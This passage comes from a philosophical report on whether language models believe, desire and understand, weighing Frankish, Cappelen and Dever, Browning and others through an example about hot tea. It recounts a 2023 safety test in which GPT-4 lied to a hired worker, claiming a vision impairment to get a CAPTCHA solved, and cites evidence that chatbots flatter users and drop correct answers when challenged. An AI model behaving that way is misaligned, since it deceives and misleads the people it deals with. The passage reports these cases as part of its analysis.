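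*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) had already described language models as playing language games only when someone prompts them, with the intent typically coming from the human operator. Frankish allows the machine one intent of its own, to make a move in the chat game, and he counts making that move as its only illocutionary act. On his account, it does not advise or warn anyone, and it performs no perlocutionary acts, even if its words alarm a reader. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means related to desire.

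Frankish argues that people do more than play the chat game, because we have to ascribe many more desires to them to predict what they do. Someone who says that the tea is too hot, for example, also puts the cup down and blows on it. He concedes that if we had only people's words to predict, assuming that they were just playing the chat game might work equally well.

### A penthouse without the lower floors

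Frankish compares a model's beliefs to what Dennett called opinions, which are bets people place on sentences they may barely understand. Both guide only what the model or person says. But people also use such commitments to decide what to do, just as a general might play a war game to decide where to put real troops. Someone who accepts that they should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, can conclude that they shouldn't eat the crackers and act on that conclusion. Frankish calls these commitments superbeliefs, and he calls the slow, conscious reasoning that uses them the supermind.

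The supermind relies on simpler capacities. A reasoner has to decide which premises to accept, which goals to pursue and whether to act on a conclusion, and in people these decisions ultimately depend on quick, unconscious processes like those of other animals. Frankish pictures the mind as a tower, again borrowing from Dennett. Creatures with fixed responses live on the ground floor. Above them are creatures that learn by trial and error, then those that can foresee the results of their actions, and then those that learn through language and culture. Explicit reasoning is the penthouse, and he says a language model has it "without the lower floors".

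This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the Balzac session, where the model had plenty of basic beliefs by the same standard as a thirsty animal. He also defines a superbelief as a basic belief that one has committed oneself to a premise, so a system without basic beliefs could not have superbeliefs either. He partly allows for this by adding that a slender competence with language supports the penthouse. Perhaps the most consistent reading is that a model has basic beliefs that affect only what it writes, which is close to the view of those who defend linguistic understanding.

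Parts of the comparison are also out of date. Frankish had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mind when he wrote that models only seem to reason because they mimic the reasoning in their training data. Developers have since trained models by rewarding correct answers, and systems that use tools go on to use their conclusions.

### Beliefs about sentences and beliefs about tea

If a model is playing a game with sentences, its beliefs may be about the sentences. It might not believe that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, only that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" can help it satisfy the maxim of quality. Frankish's suspicion that such descriptions are only notational variants gives the relabelling objection a short argument:

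1. On a shallow theory, two descriptions that predict all the same responses ascribe the same belief.
2. A text-only model responds only in text, and "it believes that the tea is hot" predicts the same text as "it believes that 'the tea is hot' is a good sentence to use here".
3. So these descriptions ascribe the same belief.
4. So anyone who says that the model has only the belief about the sentence has not denied that it believes the tea is hot.

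The maxim of quality supports the second premise because it requires sentences to be true, and whether "the tea is hot" is true depends on the tea. If the game only required sentences people often write, the two descriptions would give different predictions whenever a misconception is common.

A defender of linguistic understanding can reply that a person can believe a sentence is the right thing to say without believing what it means. A tourist might memorise the Hungarian for "the tea is hot", knowing only that it is the right thing to say when the waiter points at the cup. He says it, takes a gulp and burns his tongue, whereas someone who believed that the tea was hot would have waited. On a shallow theory these are different beliefs, because they lead to different behaviour. A text-only model has only the part of the ordinary pattern that shows up in words, and "linguistic" is a reasonable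 name for that part. Frankish uses non-verbal behaviour to explain why people have more desires than chatbots, so he should accept that it also makes a difference to what people believe.

Balzac's wedding is a poor example for noticing this, because believing that it took place in Berdychiv changes little that most people do apart from what they say. A chatbot's pattern of responses can therefore nearly match a person's. Sally is an exception, because she would have to buy a ticket. Beliefs about hot tea, however, affect what people do with their hands and mouths every day, so a model could have a nearly ordinary belief about Balzac and a merely linguistic one about tea.

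The relabeller can answer that lacking hands is different from lacking a disposition to act. A paralysed person who communicates by typing fully believes that the tea is hot, because they would wait before drinking if they could drink. The relevant question is how the model would act if it could. Engineers could test this by connecting a text-trained model to a kettle and asking it to keep the water at a drinkable temperature. If it managed sensibly without further training, that would favour the relabeller. If it could talk about heat but had to learn from scratch how to control it, that would favour the defender.

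### Does a speaker need needs?

Frankish's case against communicative desires depends on how we decide what a system wants, and Dennett gave more than one rule for this. Frankish seems to follow the rule that a system has the desires it ought to have "given its biological needs", which Stich (2011) quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. Dennett's examples are naturally evolved systems, which want food and security. In *True Believers*, Dennett instead tells us to consider a system's "place in the world and its purpose". A chatbot has a purpose, even though it has no biological needs. If its designers built it to produce true and relevant sentences, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds, the second rule gives us some reason to ascribe to it a desire to inform.

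The rule about needs would also exclude a chess computer, which has no needs but which Frankish credits with a desire to play. He can still argue that attributing one desire is simpler than attributing many, if it predicts as much. But the chat game requires a model to respond as a cooperative speaker would, and cooperative speakers inform, advise and warn people. A model that rephrases its advice until the user understands is responding as though it were trying to make the user understand, and on Frankish's definition that is enough for it to want to. "It wants to make a cooperative move" and "it wants to inform the user" may then also be two ways of saying the same thing.

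Other philosophers have drawn conclusions more favourable to models from similar theories. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss cases where a model uses a new name for a new thing. Such cases are difficult to explain if models only pass on what people have written, but a shallow theorist could account for them by crediting the model with beliefs, desires and intentions. Freire and colleagues report a similar disagreement about communicative intentions. Montemayor denied that GPT-3 had them, arguing that it had no communicative goals and could not take part in a joint activity. Attah allows that models may have them in a weak sense that depends on having a range of choices.

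A 2023 safety test of GPT-4 is difficult to describe as a mere game. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In a monologue that it had been prompted to write, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The maxim of quality would have led us to expect the truth, so to predict the lie we have to suppose that the model was trying to make the worker believe something, which is a perlocutionary aim. Even if the testers' prompt had changed the rules, as Frankish could say, a rule that requires getting help from someone gives the player a goal concerning that person. The goal came from the testers,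 much as an employee's goals often come from an employer.

Having needs may matter more for making assertions than for having aims. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker can assert something only if the people it deals with can sanction it. On this view, Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They quote Butlin and Viebahn's example of a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but losing people's trust doesn't harm it, so it doesn't seem to assert the temperature. A chatbot could similarly aim to inform people without being able to assert anything.

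Williams and Bayne reply that losing credibility isn't clearly bad for a toddler either. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is at least on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo, and they think chatbots are "proto-asserters" too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. They also observe that chatbots defend and retract claims, and appear to switch between reporting, warning and telling stories. Frankish counts all three as the same illocutionary act, but his own rules depend on the differences between them, because a false sentence breaks the maxim of quality in a report but not in a story. Cousens suggests that an utterance counts as an assertion or a promise because of what it contributes to the conversational score, a running record of what has been established, and not because of the speaker's intention. On that view, a move in the chat game could already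 be an assertion.

### Chess and human feedback

How much information is enough in a conversation depends on what the reader already knows, so a model cannot reliably follow the maxim of quantity without some sensitivity to its reader. This makes it odd to call the chat game a one-player game. In chess, by contrast, the position on the board determines who has won, whatever the opponent thinks.

Training on human feedback further weakens the comparison with chess. Frankish mentions this training only in a footnote, as a second stage that improves a model's play. But raters choose the replies they prefer, so the training rewards effects on readers, whereas a chess program is not rewarded for pleasing its opponent. This gives a shallow theorist a reason to ascribe a desire that concerns people, though it may not be a desire to inform them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*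 cites evidence that many chatbots give more positive feedback on things the user is invested in, and often abandon correct answers when the user challenges them. A desire to inform would not predict this behaviour, and neither would a desire to play the chat game, since abandoning a correct answer breaks the maxim of quality. A desire for approval predicts it better.

Stone and Stojnić also doubt that feedback gives a model the aim of conveying anything in particular, because feedback scores the text rather than what it conveys. Suppose a user asks which of two answers is right and says she thinks it is the first. If the scoring favours the word "yes", the chatbot might reply "Yes, it's the first" when the first is right and "Yes, it's the second" when the second is. A scoring system could indeed reward this, but that doesn't show that trained models behave this way.

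According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), language models have no direct access to the needs behind communication, so developers have to align their outputs with those needs, partly through human feedback. But models do seem to pick up some of what users want. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied six models and could tell from their internal activity whether a user wanted something recognised or evaluated, even in base models, which have had no training on feedback. Three of the six did not act on this by default. A model can therefore represent what a user wants without being moved to provide it, and Frankish could say that only being moved would amount to a communicative desire. The other three models did act on it, which is the kind of response a shallow theorist looks for.

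Playing the chat game may also not be a model's only goal. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a welfare assessment by the AI company Anthropic, which found that its Claude model consistently avoided activities that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations. A player who wanted only to play would have no reason to prefer one conversation to another. Frankish could treat these preferences as rules of the game that Claude learned. But if every stable preference counts as a rule, no behaviour could be evidence that a model has a second goal.

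*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post that also applies Dennett's stance, treats a model's goal as varying with its task. It says that modelling text is the model's goal in the same broad sense that reproduction is the goal of humans. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but people also want other things, such as tea, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a system with many aims.

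A chatbot's aims still have to be steady enough to explain what it does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this as the crucial question and finds that models' behavior in games suggests the right kind of planning but is not conclusive. A chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects does not have a steady desire to inform. If it kept to the answer and tried another explanation, it would be much harder to say that it was only playing a conversation game.

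## The argument that answering a question brings a whole mind with it, and the shallow reply, 2025 to 2026

Frankish credits a chatbot with countless beliefs and a single desire. Cappelen and Dever think it is hard to attribute only that much. They argue in *Going Whole Hog* that if ChatGPT understands and answers a question about hot tea, we should conclude that it also has knowledge, intentions and goals. Their conclusion, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis, is that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They set consciousness aside, partly because they doubt that the word refers to any one thing.

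### From one answer to a whole mind

The argument starts with an observation. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. It can also suggest how to spend a weekend there, and if it names the wrong author of a book and you correct it, it admits the mistake. Cappelen and Dever then add a list of links between mental states:

- Whatever understands questions in English knows what the words mean and how those meanings combine.
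- Whatever reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it.
- Whatever knows something also believes it.
- Whatever answers a question performs a speech act, which is a kind of action.
- Whatever acts has intentions.
- Whatever has intentions has goals.
- Whatever can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Applied to the reply about cold water, these links imply that the system knows how tea cools, believes the user's tea is too hot, intends to give advice, and has worked out what advice to give.

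Many philosophers instead start with theories. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for example, surveys theories of representation and then asks whether language models satisfy them. Cappelen and Dever object that all such theories are much less certain than the observation. Biologists could find frogs long before anyone knew what makes something a frog, and to learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Cappelen and Dever also trust people's ability to recognise minds, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. If pressed, they would put the reliability of this ability at "well over 99%".

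That figure comes from easy cases. Until recently, almost everything that could keep up a long conversation was human, so we could have got these cases right just by recognising people. Cappelen and Dever admit in a footnote that this method would be unreliable for minds without human bodies. They reply that we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies, but in fiction the writer has usually told us that the creature has a mind.

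People also see minds where there are none. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jacob Browning describes a 1940s experiment in which a circle and a triangle moved irregularly around a screen. Viewers said that one shape wanted to get past and that the other was being mean. Cappelen and Dever could reply that nobody still believes this after a moment's thought, whereas people who have used chatbots for years still say that chatbots answer their questions. That is a fair point about the shapes, but a judgement can also last because the misleading appearance lasts, as when a stick in water keeps looking bent.

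### Links that are evidence

Cappelen and Dever treat each link as evidence, and compare it to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones might be innocent, but that bare possibility is no reason to doubt that he is the murderer. Their argument therefore doesn't rely on the definition, accepted by some philosophers, of a belief as a state that combines with desires to produce action, which would make it impossible to have beliefs without desires. They respond to Searle's room and Block's machine in the same way. At most, these stories show that something could give good answers without understanding, which is no reason to think that ChatGPT does so.

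Treating the links as evidence protects the argument from thought experiments, but it also makes the argument depend on who is answering. Suppose a woman gets full marks in the written part of a driving test. Her marks are good evidence that she knows what the signs mean, and some evidence that she can find the brake pedal, because most people who pass have had lessons. If we then learn that she studied a book and has never sat in a car, her marks are still equally good evidence that she knows the signs, but almost no evidence that she can find the pedal.

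Cappelen and Dever allow for this in principle, since they say other evidence can defeat any of the links. They ask critics to name a specific feature that a model lacks and show that its absence matters. A text-only model's history might supply one, because the model learned to answer questions about tea roughly the way this woman learned to answer questions about driving.

### The shallow reply

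Someone who thinks that models understand only in a linguistic sense can turn this into an objection:

1. When we observe ChatGPT's replies, we learn that it answers questions in a linguistic sense. Its words fit what the user asked, and they go on fitting as the questions change.
2. The links to knowledge, belief, intention and goals hold for answering in the full sense, as people do it, with perception and action behind the words.
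3. So Cappelen and Dever use "answers" in one sense in their observation and in another in their links.
4. So the observation and the links do not establish that ChatGPT has a full-blown mind.

This is a reconstruction, though several philosophers come close to parts of it. Cappelen and Dever imagine a critic who accepts the links as defaults but thinks they fail for language models because models are so unlike us. They also quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who thinks a model's outputs have meaning but are not assertions, because they are produced to be plausible rather than true. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, a direct response to the Whole Hog Thesis, agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy of language assumes human speakers, but denies that meaningful words are any evidence of a mind.

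The shallow reply is a bigger concession than Borg makes, because under it we can say that ChatGPT understands, knows and intends things, as long as we add "linguistically" to each verb.

### The links in the tea example

Whether the reply works depends partly on whether each link still holds with that word added.

| Link | What a person has | A linguistic version | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
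| Understanding to meanings | Knows what "hot" means and can feel that a cup is hot | Tells "too hot to drink" from "hot enough to drink" and draws the right conclusions from each | Yes |
| Answers to knowledge | Knows that a lid keeps tea hot, and puts one on | Gets this right in unfamiliar cases and explains why | Yes, where people have written enough about the subject |
| Knowledge to belief | Waits before drinking | Relies on the same claim in later replies | Yes |
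| Answering to action | Gives a friend advice | Produces advice | Only if replying is something the system does |
| Action to intention | Means to stop the friend burning her mouth | Chooses words for what they will convey | Disputed |
| Intention to goals | Wants her to enjoy her tea | Keeps trying until the question has an answer | In part |
| Goals and answers to reasoning | Works out what to do and does it | Works out what to do and writes it down | Yes |

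Cappelen and Dever's account of belief fits the linguistic version fairly well. A person who says that tea cools faster without a lid usually believes it already. They suggest that ChatGPT may instead believe it because training has disposed it to say so. They compare this disposition to our feeling that a sentence is ungrammatical, which counts as evidence for us even if we can't state the rule. A belief that rests on such a disposition is close to what the other side means by a linguistic belief, though Cappelen and Dever don't mean that it is a lesser kind of belief.

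Such a belief can respond to evidence if someone types it in. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that they had drawn a marble at random from a bag containing 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. It was 99.9 per cent confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. A model could likewise revise its belief about the tea if a user mentioned that it had stood for two hours.

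The link from action to intention is harder to defend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think meaningful speech requires intentions, but they argue in the opposite direction, from the absence of intentions to the absence of meaning. Cappelen and Dever answer arguments of this form by saying that the right conclusion depends on which claim has better support. If we have strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith has no gun, we may reasonably conclude that he has one. They think the experience of hundreds of millions of users outweighs any theory about what models lack.

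Those users, though, have mostly observed that the replies suit their questions, which both sides accept. Better evidence of an intention would be a model that rewords what it said to get the same point across. Suppose it writes "let it stand", the user asks why she should stand up, and the model explains that it meant the tea. An intention that explains this correction is linguistic in that the model carries it out in text, but it is about what the user understands rather than about the text.

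Cappelen and Dever argue that training can give a network an aim, just as natural selection gave hearts the purpose of pumping blood. They add that the people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to say true things, and they think this gives the model the aim of telling the truth. The comparison makes it plausible that a model has some aim. It gives less support to the aim of telling the truth, because in pretraining, predicting a common false sentence improves the model's score as much as predicting a common true one.

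Reasoning is a different problem for the shallow reply. A person who calculates on paper how long tea takes to cool also reasons in symbols. If a model goes through the same steps, it is hard to see what its merely linguistic reasoning lacks, at least until it has to act on the answer.

### How the reply differs from atomism

Cappelen and Dever discuss an opponent they call the atomist, who agrees that models answer questions but denies that anything follows about the rest of their minds. In their example, Adam asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude says Madrid. Adam accepts that this is an answer but denies that Claude knows what the capital is.

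If Adam never infers knowledge from correct answers, he will have trouble finding out what anybody knows. Teachers rely on that inference when they set tests, and we rely on it when we go back to a friend who was right about the last film she recommended. If Adam makes the inference for people but not for Claude, he needs a reason, or he is guilty of special pleading. He also can't explain why Claude keeps getting things right. Each correct answer looks like a fluke to him, so he can't tell whether it would be sensible to ask Claude about Portugal.

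Adam could answer the charge about flukes if models just stitched together passages from existing texts. Their answers would then be correct because the passages were, and the models would need no knowledge of their own. This explanation fails when nobody has written the relevant passages. Cappelen and Dever suggest asking for a plan to trap a mongoose with a snowplow, a pane of glass, three hammers and a bottle of glue. They report that models answer such requests with detailed plans that are about as workable as the supplies allow, so whatever produces the plans is more general than a store of passages.

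A defender of the shallow reply can accept all this. She can say that Claude has linguistic knowledge about Spain, which explains its success and gives us reason to expect more of it. She also has a reason to treat a text-only system differently from a person, because it learned everything about Spain through words. But even for people, knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain involves hardly anything except words, so linguistic knowledge of this fact seems to be ordinary knowledge. The qualification "linguistic" is more plausible for knowledge of heat, so anyone who uses it should expect it to apply to some subjects and not to others.

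### Loose talk, pretence and "understands linguistically"

Cappelen and Dever consider two ways in which people might not mean it when they say that a chatbot understood them. People might be speaking loosely, as when they say at 11:55 that it is noon, or they might be pretending, as children do when they use leaves as teacups. Cappelen and Dever propose several tests.

One test of whether people mean something literally is to challenge them on it. A man who says that his refrigerator is angry will take it back if asked whether refrigerators can be angry, and explain that the ice machine is broken. A woman who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and add that it gave her several routes. Another test uses words such as "roughly" and "exactly", which adjust how loosely we are speaking. If dinner will be ready in "roughly an hour", the time is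 approximate. But if Claude "roughly answered" a question, it gave an answer that was slightly off the point, rather than doing something that merely resembled answering.

We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question. Simon answered it literally, and the sentence uses the verb only once, so presumably ChatGPT answered it literally too. Finally, loose talk normally has a precise counterpart, such as "it is five to twelve", but people have no precise alternative to saying that chatbots answer.

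Pretence doesn't fit any better. Children who pretend a leaf is a teacup can stop playing, and if the wind blows the leaf away, they can decide whether someone has lost a teacup. Chatbot users never stop playing, and they never seem to decide what a reply will count as in a game.

These tests support the view that people mean what they say about chatbots. They don't show that what people say is true, since people also meant it literally when they called whales fish. But the tests help show what sort of claim "it understands linguistically" is. Suppose someone says a model understood her message about the tea. Asked whether it really did, she says yes, because it told her to add cold water and warned her not to add too much. Asked whether it knows what a scald is like, she says no, it only knows what people write about scalds. She has limited her claim without withdrawing it, as someone does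 who says a friend understands Hungarian and then adds that he can read it but not follow a conversation.

The test with "roughly" gives a similar result, because "linguistically" describes which abilities the model has, while "roughly" would describe how close the claim is to the truth. People say that students "sort of" understand something as often as they say it of machines, and they mean that the student's understanding is poor.

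The claim that "it understood me" has no precise counterpart is more interesting, because "it understands linguistically" could be one. The original remark would begin to look loose if users agreed that this was all they had ever meant, but it would stand if they took "linguistically" as further information about how the model understands. Nobody cited here has asked users which of these they would say.

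The shallow reply has the most trouble with sentences that apply one verb to both a person and a language model. "Simon and ChatGPT both understood the question" sounds normal, whereas "the tea and the stolen watch were both hot" sounds like a joke, because "hot" has a different meaning for each. If "understood" and "answered" had a full sense and a linguistic sense, we would expect the sentence about Simon to sound like a joke too. Step 3 of the shallow reply, the claim that Cappelen and Dever use "answers" in two senses, is therefore probably false.

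The reply can still work without that step. A snail and an aeroplane can both travel from Leeds to York in the same sense of "travel", but we can't conclude that the snail flies because the aeroplane does. Perhaps "answers" likewise has one undemanding sense that covers both people and models. Cappelen and Dever's mistake would then be to generalise from the way people answer to a system that learned to answer in another way. This objection is better than the original one, and it is a suitable objection to an argument from evidence, because evidence about one group often doesn't apply to another.

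If "answers" has a single sense, "knows" and "believes" presumably do as well, and we then have to accept that Simon and ChatGPT both know that a lid keeps tea hot. "Linguistically" would describe how the model knows it, just as "by air" describes how someone travelled.

### Does a complete linguistic mind differ from a mind?

People who travel by air still travel. The relabelling objection, that linguistic understanding is ordinary understanding with an idle adjective, makes the same point about minds:

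1. If every link on Cappelen and Dever's list holds in a linguistic version, then linguistic beliefs, intentions and goals relate to one another just as ordinary ones do.
2. States that relate to one another in this way are beliefs, intentions and goals.
3. So a system with a complete set of linguistic states has a mind, and "linguistic" only tells us that it communicates in text.

Cappelen and Dever can't use this argument as it stands. Premise 2 is a form of functionalism, the view that a state's role makes it the mental state it is, and they insist that they are not functionalists. They accept that something could have all the right connections among its states and still have no mind. They would say that such connections are strong evidence of a mind, and that nobody has given a good reason to discount that evidence. A shallow theory of attitudes does support premise 2, so the objection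 is strongest when someone like Frankish makes it.

Premise 1 also has a gap. None of the seven links goes from seeing or feeling something to believing it, or from intending something to moving a hand. In Sellars's terms, the list covers moves within the language game and the act of making them, but not entries into the game from perception or departures from it into action. A system could satisfy the whole list and still lack these connections. Cappelen and Dever regard the list as a scheme they can extend, but extending it in this direction would add links that a text-only model doesn't have.

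They would reply that a thinker doesn't need these connections. They test any proposed condition for having a mind by asking whether every human thinker meets it. People differ widely in their senses, bodies and ways of life, and a condition that excluded blind or paralysed people would obviously be wrong.

This is a good test of any single condition. But people who lack some connections to the world have others, as Helen Keller did, so such examples can't show that a thinker could be connected to the world through language alone.

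Cappelen and Dever also argue that a text-only model does have a connection to the world, because its training text came from people who saw and touched things. They compare learning from such text to "wearing gloves to get a better grip". They also suggest that a model's tendency to continue a text in a certain way might be a kind of perception that humans lack. On this view, a model that completes a sentence about the capital of Mongolia is, in its own way, perceiving what the capital is.

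The suggestion is easier to accept for the name of Mongolia's capital than for the temperature of a user's tea. The name stays the same for years, and thousands of writers have recorded it. The temperature changes by the minute, and the model can learn about it only from the user, who may be wrong or joking. If this indirect connection is enough, a complete linguistic mind is a mind with an unusual sense organ, and the relabelling objection succeeds. If it isn't, the word "linguistic" identifies something the model really lacks, at least for states about its immediate surroundings.

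### Browning and the charge of emptiness

The opposite objection, the emptiness objection, is that "linguistic" does mean something is missing, and that what remains is not an intentional state. Browning comes close to this position in *Intentionality All-Stars Redux*, his article on whether language models know what they are talking about. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he says he doesn't mind calling models' skill with words "understanding" in a very loose sense, but he denies that they have the intentionality that real comprehension requires.

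Browning takes his conditions for intentionality from Immanuel Kant, who asked how our experiences can be about a world that exists independently of us. Browning assigns the conditions to positions on a baseball field, an image he adapts from the philosopher John Haugeland.

| Position | Condition | What it would require in the tea example |
|---|---|---|
| First base | Formal competence, or command of logical structure | Telling "the tea is hot and the milk is not" from "the milk is hot and the tea is not" |
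| Second base | Rationality, or purposeful behaviour guided by beliefs | Choosing advice that would in fact cool the tea |
| Shortstop | Objectivity, or a grasp of a world that makes sentences true or false | Treating "the tea is hot" as false if the tea is cold, whatever the user typed |
| Third base | A unified self that takes responsibility for its claims | Defending the advice, or admitting that it was wrong |

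Browning argues that a system must meet all four conditions for its words to be about the world in the full sense, and that language models meet none of them properly. In his favourite example, from a 2022 paper, a model asked how to get a couch onto a roof without stairs or a pulley might suggest inflating the couch so that it floats up, or lowering it from the back of a truck. He also cites research in which models mixed up which property belonged to which object, or failed to account for how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

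These examples are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Browning says that models have remained poor at everyday physics, but the couch example is four years old, and such failures have often disappeared quickly. Cappelen and Dever describe a set of puzzles about stacking coloured blocks, for which one early model produced a workable plan 1 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for people. When they tried simple versions on ChatGPT 3.5, it had no difficulty. Current models also write long working programs, which would be hard to do if they were generally unable to handle "not" or to keep properties with the right objects, since a single mistake of either kind can stop a program from running.

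Even when a model's failure is real, people can disagree about what it shows. ChatGPT 3.5 once told Cappelen and Dever that Dave Yeates held the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, in about five hours and two minutes. When they then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said no. They deny that these answers show the model has no beliefs, because eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and make things up. They prefer an explanation that treats the model as a thinker. One such explanation is that the question assumed somebody had walked across, so a model with a strong urge to answer had no sensible answer to give.

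Browning's best example, the couch, fits a shallow grasp at least as well as it fits no grasp at all. "Lower it from a truck" is an absurd plan, but Browning himself sees how the model might have got there. If the question forbids ways of raising something, lowering is the obvious alternative in language. A system with nothing behind its words could make this mistake, but so could one that knew a lot about how people use "raise" and "lower" and little about couches.

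Browning's remarks about animals support the same conclusion. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the direction and number of their steps. When researchers fitted ants with stilts at the far end of a journey, the ants took the usual number of steps, which were now longer, and walked past the nest. Browning uses the case to show how inflexible a clever ability can be. Yet the ants were wrong about where the nest was, and only a state that is about something can be wrong about it. He accepts that animals have a derivative kind of intentionality, which he calls "ersatz", Haugeland's term, and he separates Kant's problem from the narrower question of how a rat's inner map comes to be about one maze and not another.

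In this report's terms, a state about a nest is intentional, however limited it is. Browning's conditions therefore describe a rational mind with a comprehensive view of its world, and a system can fail them and still have some states about things. He thinks anything that uses language as well as people do should meet all of them. Much like Cappelen and Dever's links, this expectation is based on human speakers, and language models may be the first speakers it doesn't fit.

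New test results bear less on the condition about the self. According to the podcast's summary, a next-token predictor "simply cannot" take responsibility for a claim. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe, and to what Cappelen and Dever call the "just an X" fallacy. What would count as a model taking responsibility is still a good question, since a chatbot that apologises for a correct answer as readily as for a mistake does not stand by its answers.

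A stricter version of the emptiness objection is that all of a model's aboutness is derived, so none of it belongs to the model. Cappelen and Dever answer with the example of Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. Like Burge's patient, she depends on other people, in her case physicists, for the content of her thought, but the thought is hers. They add, much as Dennett did, that even her perceptual beliefs get their content from evolution.

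The example shows that a state can get its content from elsewhere and still be a genuine belief. It doesn't show that every such state is a belief, because the sentence in Alex's textbook gets its content from the same physicists and isn't one. Unlike the textbook, Alex draws conclusions from the sentence, doubts it, and gives it up if a physicist tells her that she has misunderstood. A model also does at least some of this.

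### What each side still has to show

Linguistic understanding has to be able to occur without full understanding. Its defenders have no example of this for the capital of Spain. For heat, they can point to a system connected to hot things only through text, but they must explain why it matters to have some other connection when no particular one is needed. Cappelen and Dever have to show that a connection through other people's sentences can serve just as well, even for things that no writer has described, such as the cup on the user's table.

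If the qualification is right, good answers about lids and milk should be a poor sign of success with things that people seldom write down. If the links hold as Cappelen and Dever state them, models' performance should show no special drop on those things. Cappelen and Dever partly protect their view by allowing that models may reason badly where we reason well, and the reverse. But then they need to say which pattern of failure would count against the Whole Hog Thesis. So far, their main example of a system that falls short is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies.

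Finally, the state has to be correct or incorrect about tea, and not only about sentences. Defenders of a merely linguistic state must find errors that make sense only as errors about the tea. Cappelen and Dever would take the model's false reply as good evidence of a false belief. They expect little help from looking inside the network, because they think that finding an internal pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. They point out that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought of Aristotle, that person would not be thinking of Argentina. Their main evidence is therefore conversation, but a model that wrongly believes the tea is hot may, for a while, write exactly what a model without beliefs would write. Browning has the opposite difficulty of explaining why an ant that miscounts its way home is wrong about its nest, while a model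 that warns a user about cold tea is not wrong about anything.

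## Other ways to qualify a mental state: kinds, degrees and "quasi" versions, 2021 to 2026

Philosophers have added several qualifiers, including "linguistically", to claims about what models understand, believe or say. The qualifiers are easy to confuse because each amounts to "yes, but only in a sense". In the tea example, it matters what each qualifier removes from the claim and what it leaves.

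### Kinds of understanding

Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson argue in *The Singleton Fallacy* that critics of language models wrongly treat understanding as a single thing, when the everyday word covers many abilities. People can show that they understand "perform a backflip and land in a split" by writing sensibly about acrobatics, pointing to a gymnast doing it, or trying it themselves. Someone can have one of these abilities without another. If a person carrying a heavy load approaches a door and calls out "door!", a bystander who answers "yes, it is" knows the word and what it refers to, but has missed what the person wants.

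Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish three kinds of understanding. Structural understanding is the ability to use words coherently, referential understanding is the ability to identify the things words stand for, and social understanding is the ability to work out what speakers intend. They add a possible fourth kind, performative understanding, which is the ability to do what the words describe, or at least to try. A text-only model with structural understanding of "hot" can explain why a hot cup needs a lid but cannot find the hot cup. Calling its understanding "structural" limits the claim to skill with words. Sahlgren and Carlsson see no theoretical reason to deny that this skill is real understanding.

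Of these proposals, this one is the closest to linguistic understanding, and it offers a reply to the relabelling objection. Structural understanding can be a real kind of understanding while the adjective still indicates which abilities to expect. The proposal also explains why systems are hard to rank by how much they understand. A scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables can recognise a few of its users' intentions. If understanding were only a matter of grasping intentions, this chatbot would understand language better than a model that does almost as well as people on reading tests.

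It is less clear what structural understanding is about. Sahlgren and Carlsson write that it "does not extend beyond the language system". If so, a model that warns a user about cold tea is not wrong about the tea. But they also say that a system can learn about the world by reading. They imagine that Bender and Koller's octopus has tapped a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years instead of one telegraph line. It might then give useful advice about fighting a bear with sticks, though it could not recognise a bear. Such advice seems to rest on knowledge about bears. Perhaps the octopus has that knowledge but acquires and uses it only through language, in which case its grasp of bears is shallow.

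Sahlgren and Carlsson end by arguing that the question of "true" understanding will become redundant as systems grow more complex. Their example is a robot doorman that sees a resident's boxes, hears "door!" and opens the door. It would be strange to deny that the doorman understood, but the doorman has all four abilities to some degree. A text-only model has at most two, so the question is not redundant for the model.

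### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the question of whether models believe anything. His 2025 paper "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" begins its account of belief with interpretivism, Dennett's kind of theory. Under interpretivism, a system has a belief if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. If this is true, models plausibly have beliefs, since we naturally interpret a model working on a puzzle as wanting to help and believing it has found the solution. However, Chalmers notes that most philosophers reject interpretivism.

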